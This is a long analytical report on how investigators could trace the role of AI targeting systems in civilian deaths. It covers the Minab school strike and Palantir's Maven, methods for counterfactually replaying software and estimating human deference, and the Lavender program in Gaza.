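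Whistleblowers can provide records that nobody else knew to ask for, but they take a serious risk. Daniel Hale, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst, leaked documents about drone strikes and was sentenced to 45 months in prison in 2021. US law protects some disclosures of classified information to inspectors general and congressional committees, but not disclosures to a UN mission or a newspaper. SB 53 protects certain safety staff at AI companies who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but this would be little help to an engineer worried about a single air strike. An investigator should not encourage anyone to leak without making sure that person has had independent legal advice.

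### Classified military systems

The largest gap in access to records is for classified military use. A UN mission cannot compel an army to show its logs, and the developer may not be able to see them either, because the software runs on the customer's closed network. After the Minab strike, the Pentagon did not publish its inquiry and Anthropic had no access to records of how the military had used its model. When Microsoft reviewed the Israeli military's use of its services in 2025, it relied on its own business records and did not examine the military's content.

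American courts offer little help in getting records from the US government. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that § 1782 does not reach the government, when Mohamed Al-Fayed sought CIA records about the car crash that killed his son and Princess Diana. In an ordinary lawsuit, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1953. In that case, the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash had asked for the Air Force's accident report, and the government refused because the plane had carried secret equipment. The report, which became public decades later, contained little about the equipment but described maintenance failures.

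Some secrecy is justified, because a targeting log could reveal how an army intercepts phone calls, who its informants are or which signs of military activity its software looks for, and an enemy could use this to hide. But the 1953 case shows why the organisation under investigation should not decide alone what is too secret to disclose.

### Proposals for better access

The simplest improvement would be to require the army to save the logs, the software version and the database as they stood at the time of the strike whenever there is a credible report of civilian deaths. The report alone should trigger this requirement, because an officer who had to suspect the software first might never do so. The army could also deposit a hash of each day's logs with an outside body, which could then detect later changes without seeing the contents.

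Privacy is the main objection to preserving records from chatbots and feeds. In May 2025 a judge hearing the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' choices, and the obligation ended that September. A rule that covered only the accounts connected to a killing would affect far fewer people, though investigators comparing the perpetrator with other users would need some of those users' data too.

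A second proposal would give independent inspectors security clearances so they could examine classified logs and publish their conclusions without revealing secrets. The Netherlands tried something close to this after one of its aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in 2015, setting off an explosion that killed dozens of civilians. An independent commission reported in January 2025 that the Dutch had relied heavily on American intelligence that they could not properly check. The defence ministry had said that its video of the strike no longer existed, but later found a copy. Clearances would therefore not be enough unless the records are preserved, and inspectors from one country may still depend on an ally's records.

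International inspectors would face stronger resistance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a compromise called managed access lets a state cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers during an inspection. Inspectors investigating an AI system would need a different arrangement because the evidence is on the computers. They might submit questions, such as whether the program nominated a building before a certain time, and watch an army technician run the search. They would learn less than from the full log, but enough to test a narrow causal claim.

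A third option is a standing investigation board like the NTSB, with trained staff and procedures agreed before the next case. It could examine trade secrets under confidentiality rules, as the NTSB does with manufacturers' data. US law bars parties from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in damages suits. This encourages companies to cooperate, but a similar rule would be hard to accept after a possible war crime. One answer is to follow the US Air Force, which holds two inquiries after serious crashes, a confidential one to prevent further accidents and a separate one whose report is public.

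A board also needs the legal power to compel evidence and some protection from the government it investigates. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 to study major hacks, had no such power. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. A board examining its own country's air strikes would probably face more opposition than this one did.

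## Tracing one strike: the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab while children were in class. US forces were using Palantir's targeting program, the Maven Smart System, in the campaign, and critics soon suspected that AI had picked the school. Reporters and investigators have since traced much of what went wrong, but the records that would show what Maven contributed are still secret.

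### Who investigated and what they could see

The US military has by far the best access. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the Pentagon began an inquiry in March that included interviews with service members involved in the strike. The New York Times reported preliminary findings that month, and Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike on Iranian girls' school* says the early US findings pointed to US responsibility. Shalev reports that in May Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which oversees US forces in the Middle East, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

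The Pentagon has not published its findings. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes a July attempt by members of Congress to get them. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. According to Newsweek, the findings were still unreleased on 26 November.

The most detailed account of the inquiry is Bloomberg's article of 18 September, which draws on officials involved in it. According to the summary in Torpey (2026), *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, the officials described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and overreliance on Maven. They were well placed to know, but they spoke anonymously, and readers can't tell whether they were describing the inquiry's agreed conclusions or their own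 views.

Six months earlier, the news site Semafor had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign blamed the analysts who study satellite photos and build target lists. Much of the article describes how the US military normally chooses targets and what "would have" happened to this one, so it is good evidence about procedure but weaker evidence about what happened at the school.

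The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times article on the military's databases. That article is probably a reprint of one Bloomberg published in June, so it probably doesn't independently support Bloomberg's reporting. Both cover the same discovery, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the main target database, gave its comment for the Los Angeles Times story to Bloomberg. An investigator should count the two as one source, and should also remember that Bloomberg's June and September articles both draw on the same Pentagon inquiry.

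As outside investigators, Amnesty International and the UN fact-finding mission could study images and talk to witnesses, but the US government never answered the mission's letters. The evidence from both investigations is strongest on what stood at the site in Minab and what hit it.

### What the UN mission found

The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States "committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It also found that the US had not done "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective, and that this failure "went beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Torpey). None of the quoted wording mentions AI.

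Anzalone writes that the mission concluded the US "intentionally targeted a school building", which could be misread to mean that US forces knew it was a school. An Associated Press story in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, reports more clearly that the mission considered the building the intended point of impact, so the missile had not gone astray and the damage had not spread from an attack next door. That fits the mission's finding of recklessness, since people can aim at a building without being sure what it is.

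The missile hit the building it was aimed at, so investigators need to explain how that building got onto the target list and why nobody took it off. If the missile had been aimed at the compound and veered into the school, Maven's choice of targets would explain little.

Press accounts also give different death tolls. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (YAC News, 2026) gives the mission's figure for the school as at least 156. This fits the Associated Press total of 178 for two strikes, because 22 people died in the other strike, on a sports complex in Lamerd. *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Gritten, 2026) gives a total of at least 177 for both strikes. Shalev reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead at the school and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 168. "At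 least 156" is probably the safest figure.

The White House dismissed the report as the work of a council that spouts "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In the Associated Press's account, neither response included another explanation for the strike.

### From the wall to the missiles

The table below breaks the strike into links. The confidence ratings are judgments, based mainly on how each source could know what it reports.

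| Link | Source | How the source knows | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wall and separate entrances cut the school off from the military compound | Torpey; Amnesty International | Satellite images that outsiders can check | High |
| US databases still listed the site as military | Torpey; The Decoder | Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry | High |
| An analyst noted changes in 2019, but the note never reached the target database | Torpey; The Decoder | Reporting on the inquiry, probably all by Bloomberg | Fairly high |
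| Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day | Torpey | Anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg | Medium |
| Reviewers looked at the site shortly before the strike | Albergotti; The Decoder | Former officials' knowledge of normal practice | Low |
| Someone approved the strike on the strength of Maven's recommendation | None that is public | Inference from the links above | Low |
| A US missile hit the building at which it was aimed | UN mission; Cooper, as quoted by Shalev | Outside evidence, and the Pentagon's own inquiry | High |

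Builders appear to have finished the wall and entrances by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

These dates cast doubt on the common explanation that old images misled the planners. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, when the wall and the playground were already there. If both reports are right, the planners had images that should have shown a school, so newer ones might not have helped. In that case, somebody misread the images or never compared them with the label in the database.

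At least one analyst noticed the change and recorded remarks about the site in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool wasn't connected to the official target database, so the remarks never reached the people who planned the strike. The Decoder adds that people reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years late. Outdated records were a problem long before Maven. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

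It is unclear whether Maven, which Palantir designed to combine data from many sources, could read the tool that held the analyst's remarks. If it could, it recommended the site despite having access to a warning, which would count as a fault in the system. Otherwise, it had only the wrong label to work with. A list of the databases connected to Maven in February 2026 would answer this, and it should be less sensitive than the intelligence itself.

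According to Torpey, the site was entered into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. So Maven may have helped determine when US forces attacked the site, and perhaps whether they did, though it apparently did not discover it. This is the most important claim about AI in the case, and the only public evidence for it is one newspaper investigation with anonymous sources.

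The role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that the military had added to Maven, is even harder to establish. The Decoder writes, citing earlier reports, that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a more modest role, in which Claude quickly scans and summarises documents. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so some reports may have confused targets hit with targets suggested. If Claude summarised the file on the Minab site, the summary would be worth finding, because a reviewer may have read it instead of the file.

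Several checks could have caught the mistake. Albergotti's sources said that military lawyers examine the target list, which Centcom has built up over decades, and that reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they normally ask for a closer look with computer vision, which can compare old and new images. The Decoder describes another check, target vetting, in which the military tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Vetting is optional, although a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether anyone requested the image comparison or the vetting for this site.

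According to Torpey, no one from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm looked at the site before the missiles were launched. These teams had shrunk by roughly 90% in recent years, and Centcom's had gone from ten people to one. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme behind this work in 2025. The programme's plans included mapping where civilians were before an attack, which might have revealed the school.

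The school's database entry may also have carried a warning that the intelligence was outdated. PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) retells a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. PressTV is Iranian state media and has an obvious interest in the story, so investigators should go to CNN and its sources. They would need to establish whether the school's entry carried such a warning and, if so, whether Maven displayed it. A commander who dismissed a displayed warning took a known risk, but if Maven left the warning out, the commander may not have known of the risk, and Maven's design would be part of the explanation.

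Little is public about who approved the strike or what that person had seen, but more is known about the missile. Shalev notes that the US was the only country in the war firing Tomahawks, the type of cruise missile that hit the school. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites the provincial governor, who said the school was hit at 10:45 local time, an hour after the first strikes on Iran. Accounts differ on the number of missiles. The Associated Press found at least one, Torpey writes that there were two, and "triple-tap" in PressTV's headline implies three. The number doesn't affect how the school became a target, but if there were gaps between the impacts, investigators should ask whether anyone could have stopped the later missiles.

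### What Palantir and Anthropic said

According to Torpey, a Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts added that the government is mainly responsible for keeping the data accurate.

Maven may have contributed even if Palantir is right about all this. The statement concerns fault and contractual duties, but a program can work exactly as its contract requires and still move a school to the top of a list. The officials' complaint was also mostly about users, some of whom expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, although it is not clear why. If they checked less carefully because they expected Maven to flag these problems, the program affected the outcome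 even though it lacked that feature.

After the strike, Palantir added something close to that feature. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, and it has reportedly caught some anomalies. It would be unfair to treat this as an admission of fault. American courts generally do not accept later repairs as proof of fault, partly because that would discourage companies from making them. But the new feature makes it easier to specify one alternative, in which the same program has the same stale record but automatically checks for contradictions. Whether the check would have flagged the school depends on whether it had access to the 2019 remarks or public sources such as Google Maps.

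Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. He probably didn't know, since Anthropic had no access to the military's records. His statement is nearly useless as evidence either way, though people have sometimes treated it as a denial or as a sign of something to hide.

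All the parties have reasons to shift blame. Palantir wants the data to be blamed. Officers who relied on Maven may prefer to blame the software, and officials who cut the civilian-harm teams would presumably rather talk about the data or the software. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, and the officials Bloomberg cited made such statements when they blamed their own side's intelligence and images, as well as its trust in Maven.

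### Four rival explanations

The dispute over AI's role involves at least four different claims, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

There is little evidence that AI misidentified the school as a military building, as many people first assumed. The US had classified the site as military for years, and according to Albergotti, the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas this was a fixed site already on file. He also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake because an internet search would have revealed the school. This argument is weaker because a program that could have searched the internet may not have done so.

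AI could still have introduced an error later. If a reviewer asked for a computer-vision comparison and the software reported no important changes, AI would have helped to confirm a human mistake. To test this, investigators would need the logs of any image analysis that Maven ran on the site and the edit history of the database entry, which would show who first applied the military label and when.

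The claim that Maven passed on a stale record has much better support. Officials described it to Bloomberg, Semafor's sources independently blamed old information in the target list, and Palantir's statement is consistent with it. Compatible accounts from people with opposing interests are stronger evidence than several articles based on one leak. Semafor and Bloomberg do not really contradict each other, because Semafor's sources were explaining how the wrong label got into the system, and Bloomberg's were also explaining what happened to it afterwards.

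Showing that Maven passed on a stale record would not establish how much Maven mattered, because another system might have passed on the same record. The most useful evidence would be Maven's file on the site as it stood before the strike, including each entry's source and date, any warnings, and the reason for the recommendation. The file would show whether Maven only copied the wrong label or made the error worse, for example by dropping a warning or giving an old entry a high score.

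A third possibility is that targets were checked less because the work moved so fast. Target-list work that once took hours took minutes with Maven, and the administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack. Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for additional confirmations. This is plausible, since one person checking 1,000 targets in the last 48 hours before a strike, without sleeping, would have less than three minutes for each. Ten people would have almost half an hour for each target, enough to look at a map and search for the building's name.

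The same numbers are also why it is hard to blame Maven alone. Staffing decisions cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and the team would have been just as small if planners had drawn up the list by hand. But commanders might not have attempted 1,000 strikes in a day with so few reviewers if software had not made it possible. The cuts and the software may each have mattered because of the other, in which case it would be a mistake to divide the blame into percentages that add up to 100.

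There is also evidence that more time would not have saved the school. People had reviewed the building several times over the years without correcting the database. A reviewer with an extra half hour might have spent it comparing the same old image with the same wrong label. The decisive evidence would be the review log for the Minab site, including how long each reviewer spent and what they opened. Investigators should compare it with the logs for other targets on the list. If reviewers who spent longer, or who opened recent images, removed many more civilian sites, haste probably mattered. If they removed hardly any, the problem was probably the material they were given.

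Finally, Maven may have made no difference. The site had been in US databases for years, it was probably on Centcom's standing target list, and planners who trusted the list would have had little reason to leave it out. Saving a few hours of work on the list would also matter little if the military had been preparing the attack for weeks. Of the four claims, this one gets the least attention, perhaps because it does little to support either critics or defenders of AI.

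But the claim has to cover the timing of the strike as well as the target. Suppose that planners working by hand would also have bombed the site, but would have ranked it lower and reached it on the third day of the war. The building would still have been destroyed, but the classrooms would probably have been empty, because schools are unlikely to stay open for long under bombardment. In that case, Maven would have contributed to the children's deaths by bringing the strike forward. Torpey's detail that Maven recommended the site for the first day is therefore important, and it would help to know whether the recommendation changed a date that planners had already set.

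A dated copy of the target list from before Maven processed it could settle whether Maven made a difference. If the site was already on the list for the first day, the case that it made none would be strong. If the site was listed without a date, or low in the order, Maven's ranking may be why the missiles reached Minab during school hours. If the site was missing, the officials' account of how it entered Maven would need explaining. The military's planners must have had some list of candidates to feed into the program, so such a file probably existed, and the Pentagon's investigators may well have seen it. Even with the list, investigators would have to estimate what planners would have done next without Maven, which may require rerunning part of the decision.

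On the public evidence, it is likely that Maven passed on a stale record, quite possible that its speed or its users' trust in it weakened the checking, and unlikely that AI first mistook the school for a military site. Whether the children would have lived without Maven is much more uncertain. Someone who is 90% sure that Maven handled the record could reasonably put the chance that they would have at perhaps 10% to 60%. A few pages of the Pentagon's files might move that figure close to zero or well above one half.

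## Rerunning the decision without the AI system

The Pentagon's files may show what Maven recommended about the school in Minab, but no file can show what planners would have done without it. Investigators can estimate this by replaying the software on its original inputs, changing one thing to see whether the output changes, and then working out how people would have responded. Replaying the software is fairly easy, because a program can repeat a decision hundreds of times without earlier runs affecting later ones. People's responses are much harder to reconstruct and account for most of the uncertainty.

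### Replaying the software

Suppose a program recommended bombing a hospital that occupies a former barracks, and the target database still listed the building as a barracks. The investigator should first make fixed copies of everything that could have affected the output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the model version, the steps that prepare the data, the settings, the random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices), the state of any databases and tools, and the routing that determines which model handles a request. If the program ranks targets, the copies must also include the other candidates, because the same building could rank fourth on one list and fortieth on another.

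The next step is to test the replay itself by running the original inputs unchanged. If the logged score for the building is 91 and the replay gives scores close to that, the copy is probably good. If the replay never recommends the building, something is probably missing from it, and the result doesn't show that the program played no part. The missing piece could be a temporary fault. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer support agent that normally looks up a customer's past orders but gives generic advice when the order system limits its requests. A replay run when the order system isn't limiting requests would not reproduce the bad advice.

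Once the replay works, the investigator changes one factor. To test the stale record, they could replace "barracks" with "hospital" and leave the images and intelligence reports alone. Deleting the record would instead test whether the program would have found the building with no entry at all. A correction might also have had side effects in real life, such as somebody adding the hospital to a list of protected sites, so the investigator should state whether the altered version includes them. Changing two factors together is also worthwhile after testing each alone, because either error might have been enough on its own.

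One run is enough if the program always gives the same output for the same input. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single run that recommends the hospital shows only that this could happen. Reusing the original seed may reproduce the original output, which helps confirm that the copy is right. To estimate how likely the recommendation was, the investigator needs many runs with different seeds. If the program recommends the hospital in 18 of 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. With 180 of 200, the range narrows to between 85% and 93%.

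Replay often fails because the original system no longer exists. The developer may have retired the model or updated it without telling anyone. An investigator can then test the versions from just before and just after the missing one. If both recommend the hospital as a target, the missing version probably would have too, though updates can have unexpected effects. The investigator can also test a surrogate, a different model that behaves similarly, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun have low confidence in causal conclusions from surrogates. Changed data is easier to handle if the army kept backups or an edit history, since the investigator can restore the database as it stood that morning.

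Chatbot conversations are also hard to replay because if one reply changes, the user might have written something different next, and the rest of the recorded conversation is no longer a realistic input. A replay can show whether another version of the chatbot would have refused the first dangerous request, but not what the user would have done after the refusal.

### Estimating what people would have done

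For the hospital, investigators need to know how often officers would approve the program's recommendation, and how often analysts working without the program would have nominated the building. The best method is probably a blinded exercise in which comparable analysts choose targets from the files that existed before the strike, without knowing which site the investigators are interested in or what happened to it.

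The blinding matters because people's expectations affect what they see. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. An analyst who knows the building was a hospital will notice the ambulances in the yard at once. If the strike is so well known that analysts might recognize the site, investigators may have to disguise the location or use other sites with the same kind of error.

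The exercise should also reproduce the workload. An analyst given only the hospital's file may well call the hospital a barracks, but in the real war she might never have reached that file. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) illustrates the difference in scale with a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. Participants should therefore get the whole queue of candidate sites and the original deadline, and ideally be as tired as the real staff. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

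Deciding who counts as a comparable analyst is hard. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. Analysts who have used a targeting program for years may similarly nominate the sites it would have chosen. They are the right participants for testing what would have happened if the army had switched the program off that morning. To test what would have happened if the army had never bought it, investigators need analysts who have never used it, who may be hard to find.

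Approval and override rates from the army's logs are easier to obtain than exercise results, and they reflect decisions made under real pressure. But an officer may approve 95% of a program's recommendations because most of them are easy cases, so the investigator should look at the rate for sites like the hospital. These rates also miss any influence the program has on which sites the officer sees. Even if he rejects half of them, he has no say over sites that never appeared on his screen. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI-enabled workflows can narrow a commander's options before he knows there is a choice to make.

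Review times are more informative when compared with times from an exercise. If officers in the exercise need at least five minutes to notice the ambulances, and the log shows that the real reviewer closed the file after 40 seconds, he probably didn't notice them.

Interviews can help explain a decision, but people may leave out what influenced them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary wartime choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of them changed their answers, in almost the same proportion for both kinds of adviser. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 changed again. The cadets explained their choices by citing outcomes, duties and personal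 values as well as trust in the adviser. Someone who heard only these explanations could easily underestimate the effect of the advice. But no group answered again without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

Self-reports do contain some information. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to tell real faces from synthetic ones with guidance that was wrong half the time. Those who said they always used the guidance were less accurate than those who said they ignored it, as one would expect.

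### How much people defer to a machine

Experiments on automation bias have produced very different results. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone strikes, with 135 and 423 civilian participants. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians, and had to remember how one had been marked. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the first and from 65% to 41% in the second.

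Military cadets deferred much less in a different task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their minds. On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for factors such as age and knowledge of AI.

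Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. They couldn't test whether people miss a threat when the system gives no alert.

Training may explain part of the gap between the two studies, but the difference between the tasks probably explains more, since even the untrained public deferred much less in the aircraft task. Participants in that task could check the easier images against a guide, while those in the drone task had to rely on memory because the markings had disappeared. An officer with recent, clear images of the hospital is in a position more like the cadets'. If he has only the program's label and a blurred photograph, the drone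 experiments may be a better comparison.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced people. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. An officer who has seen hundreds of good recommendations may be just as poorly prepared to spot a bad one.

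*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closest to real targeting because it used a replica of a real targeting support system, and it found no automation bias. The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, who helped to run the study, writes that participants approved strikes more readily when a human intelligence officer recommended them than when the system did, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. He warns that this is one study with clear limitations. The study is good evidence against assuming that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes, but people may be more careful in an experiment than in a war. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical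 Decision Making in Military Contexts*, a study from the Australian Army's research centre, also found no significant influence on choices, though its findings are preliminary.

Several of these experiments also compared AI advice with the same advice from a person, and the difference was usually small. In the study by Pearson and colleagues, participants followed wrong guidance on an average of 17.9 of 40 faces when it came from an AI and 16.7 when it came from people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So wrong advice seems to mislead people mostly because it is advice, whoever gives it. In the hospital case, any special trust the officer had in machines may therefore matter less than whether a human analyst would have made the same wrong recommendation.

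Investigators can't take an approval rate from any of these studies, but they can copy some of the methods. They should plant some wrong recommendations in the exercise and describe the program to participants as the army described it to its officers. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Investigators should also measure decisions as well as impressions. Stewart and Kukucka gave 149 people random "confidence scores" for possible face matches, and the scores affected how similar the faces looked to them but not which person they identified.

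### An invented strike

Suppose investigators of the hospital bombing replay the program 200 times with the stale record, and it recommends the site in 184 runs. According to the air force's logs, officers approve 95% of the program's recommendations for similar sites. The probability of a strike is therefore 184/200 × 0.95, or about 0.87.

Forty different analysts then do the exercise with the same stale record but without the program, and 12 of them nominate the hospital. Officers approve 80% of analysts' comparable nominations, so the probability of a strike is 12/40 × 0.80, or 0.24. Finally, the investigators correct the record and replay the program another 200 times.

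| Version of events | Hospital nominated | Nominations approved | Probability of a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with the stale record | 184 of 200 replays | 95% | 0.87 |
| Analysts with the stale record, no program | 12 of 40 exercises | 80% | 0.24 |
| Program with a corrected record | 6 of 200 replays | 95% | 0.03 |

As in the earlier example of the hateful feed, these figures only bound the probability of necessity, which here is the probability that the hospital would have escaped without the program. With the unrounded strike probability of 0.874, the lower bound is (0.874 − 0.24)/0.874, or 0.73, and the upper bound is (1 − 0.24)/0.874, or 0.87. If the chance events that affect the program are unrelated to those that affect the analysts, the probability of necessity is 0.76.

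The same calculation for the stale record gives a probability of necessity between 0.97 and 1. The stale record is the stronger cause, because correcting it would have cut the probability of a strike to 0.03, while removing the program would have cut it only to 0.24. Both are causes, since either change would probably have saved the hospital. The two probabilities aren't shares of the blame, so they can add up to more than 1. Given the stale record, a strike was much more likely with the program than with the analysts alone.

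The figure of 0.03 may be too high, because officers would probably approve fewer than the assumed 95% of recommendations to bomb a building labelled as a hospital. But it may be too low, because it leaves out the chance that an analyst would have nominated the hospital after the program did not. Giving the corrected record to another group of analysts would help to settle this.

The weakest number is the 12 out of 40. With so few exercises, the 95% confidence interval for the analysts' nomination rate runs from about 18% to 45%. If the true rate is 45%, the probability of necessity for the program is between 0.58 and 0.73, and if it is 18%, between 0.83 and 0.98. A report should therefore give a range of roughly 0.58 to 0.98, even before accounting for errors in the approval rates. More exercises would hardly narrow this range, because halving the width of the confidence interval would take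 about 160 of them, and an army may not have 160 suitable analysts who haven't heard about the strike. Reusing analysts would not solve this, because they would recognise the hospital the second time.

These results would give a UN mission reasonable grounds to believe that the air force would not have bombed the hospital without the program. They would probably also meet a civil court's "more likely than not" standard, since the lower bound of 0.58 is above one half. But if the analysts' true nomination rate were 45% and officers would have approved all their nominations, the lower bound would fall to 0.48. The results would not prove the claim beyond reasonable doubt or meet the International Court of Justice's "fully conclusive" standard, because there could be more than one chance in four that the air force would have bombed the hospital anyway. The evidence that the stale record was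 a cause is much stronger, but a criminal court would still have to decide who was responsible for the record and what that person knew.

All of this assumes the commander acted on the program's recommendation. If there is a 35% chance that he was working from a separate list planners had drawn up by hand, the lower bound for the whole claim is 0.65 × 0.73, or 0.47, and a civil court might reject it.

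## Systems that select people: Gaza and Xinjiang

A program that scores people can put thousands of names on a list, and investigators then have to work out which of those listings led to a death or detention. In the two best-known cases, the Israeli army's program Lavender and a police platform in Xinjiang, outside investigators have had no access to the systems' logs. They have relied on testimony from officers, leaked documents and their own reverse engineering of an app.

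### What six Israeli officers described

The main account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which six Israeli intelligence officers spoke anonymously. All had served in the Gaza war and used AI to generate targets. They described a program that learned the traits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, looked for the same traits among Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Officers chose the rating above which a person was marked as a target. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted them when a marked person entered his family home, and the air force then bombed the house.

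Some of the article's widely quoted figures have better support than others. Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer whom the article calls B., explained that this was the peak and that the number changed with the cut-off. The figure counts potential targets, not strikes or deaths. Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds per review, and he was describing his own routine, which was to check that the target was a man.

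The error rate of about 10% comes from intelligence staff manually checking a random sample of several hundred marked people. With 300 people in the sample, chance would shift the result by only three or four percentage points either way. The staff's definition of a correct result matters more. They were checking for affiliation with Hamas, and a source who had worked with Lavender's developers said that the training data included civil defence workers. If the staff used an equally loose definition, they could have counted a rescue worker as correctly marked. B. said that officers lowered the cut-off on days when they ran out of targets, and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence staff. The error rate on those days was probably higher than 10%.

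The article concludes that thousands of Palestinians died "because of the AI program's decisions". The best evidence for this is B.'s statement that Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war and did not know who they were. If that is right, many of the men Lavender marked would not have been on any other list. B. also said that he added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval", so he would rarely have caught a wrong name. Several officers admitted to conduct that reflects badly on themselves, and some defended the army's reliance on Lavender, which makes it less likely that they were blaming a machine to excuse themselves, though some might have found that comfortable.

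The officers' accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. According to the article, Lavender was only an aid until about two weeks into the war, when the army approved automatic use of its lists. But an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. If both are right, most of those strikes came before the approval. Another source said that a few weeks into the war, officers began tracking everyone Lavender had marked, which fits the article's conclusion better. A dated copy of the order and a list of strikes by day would probably settle the timing.

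### The army's reply and the technical evidence

The Guardian published the military's response in full in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

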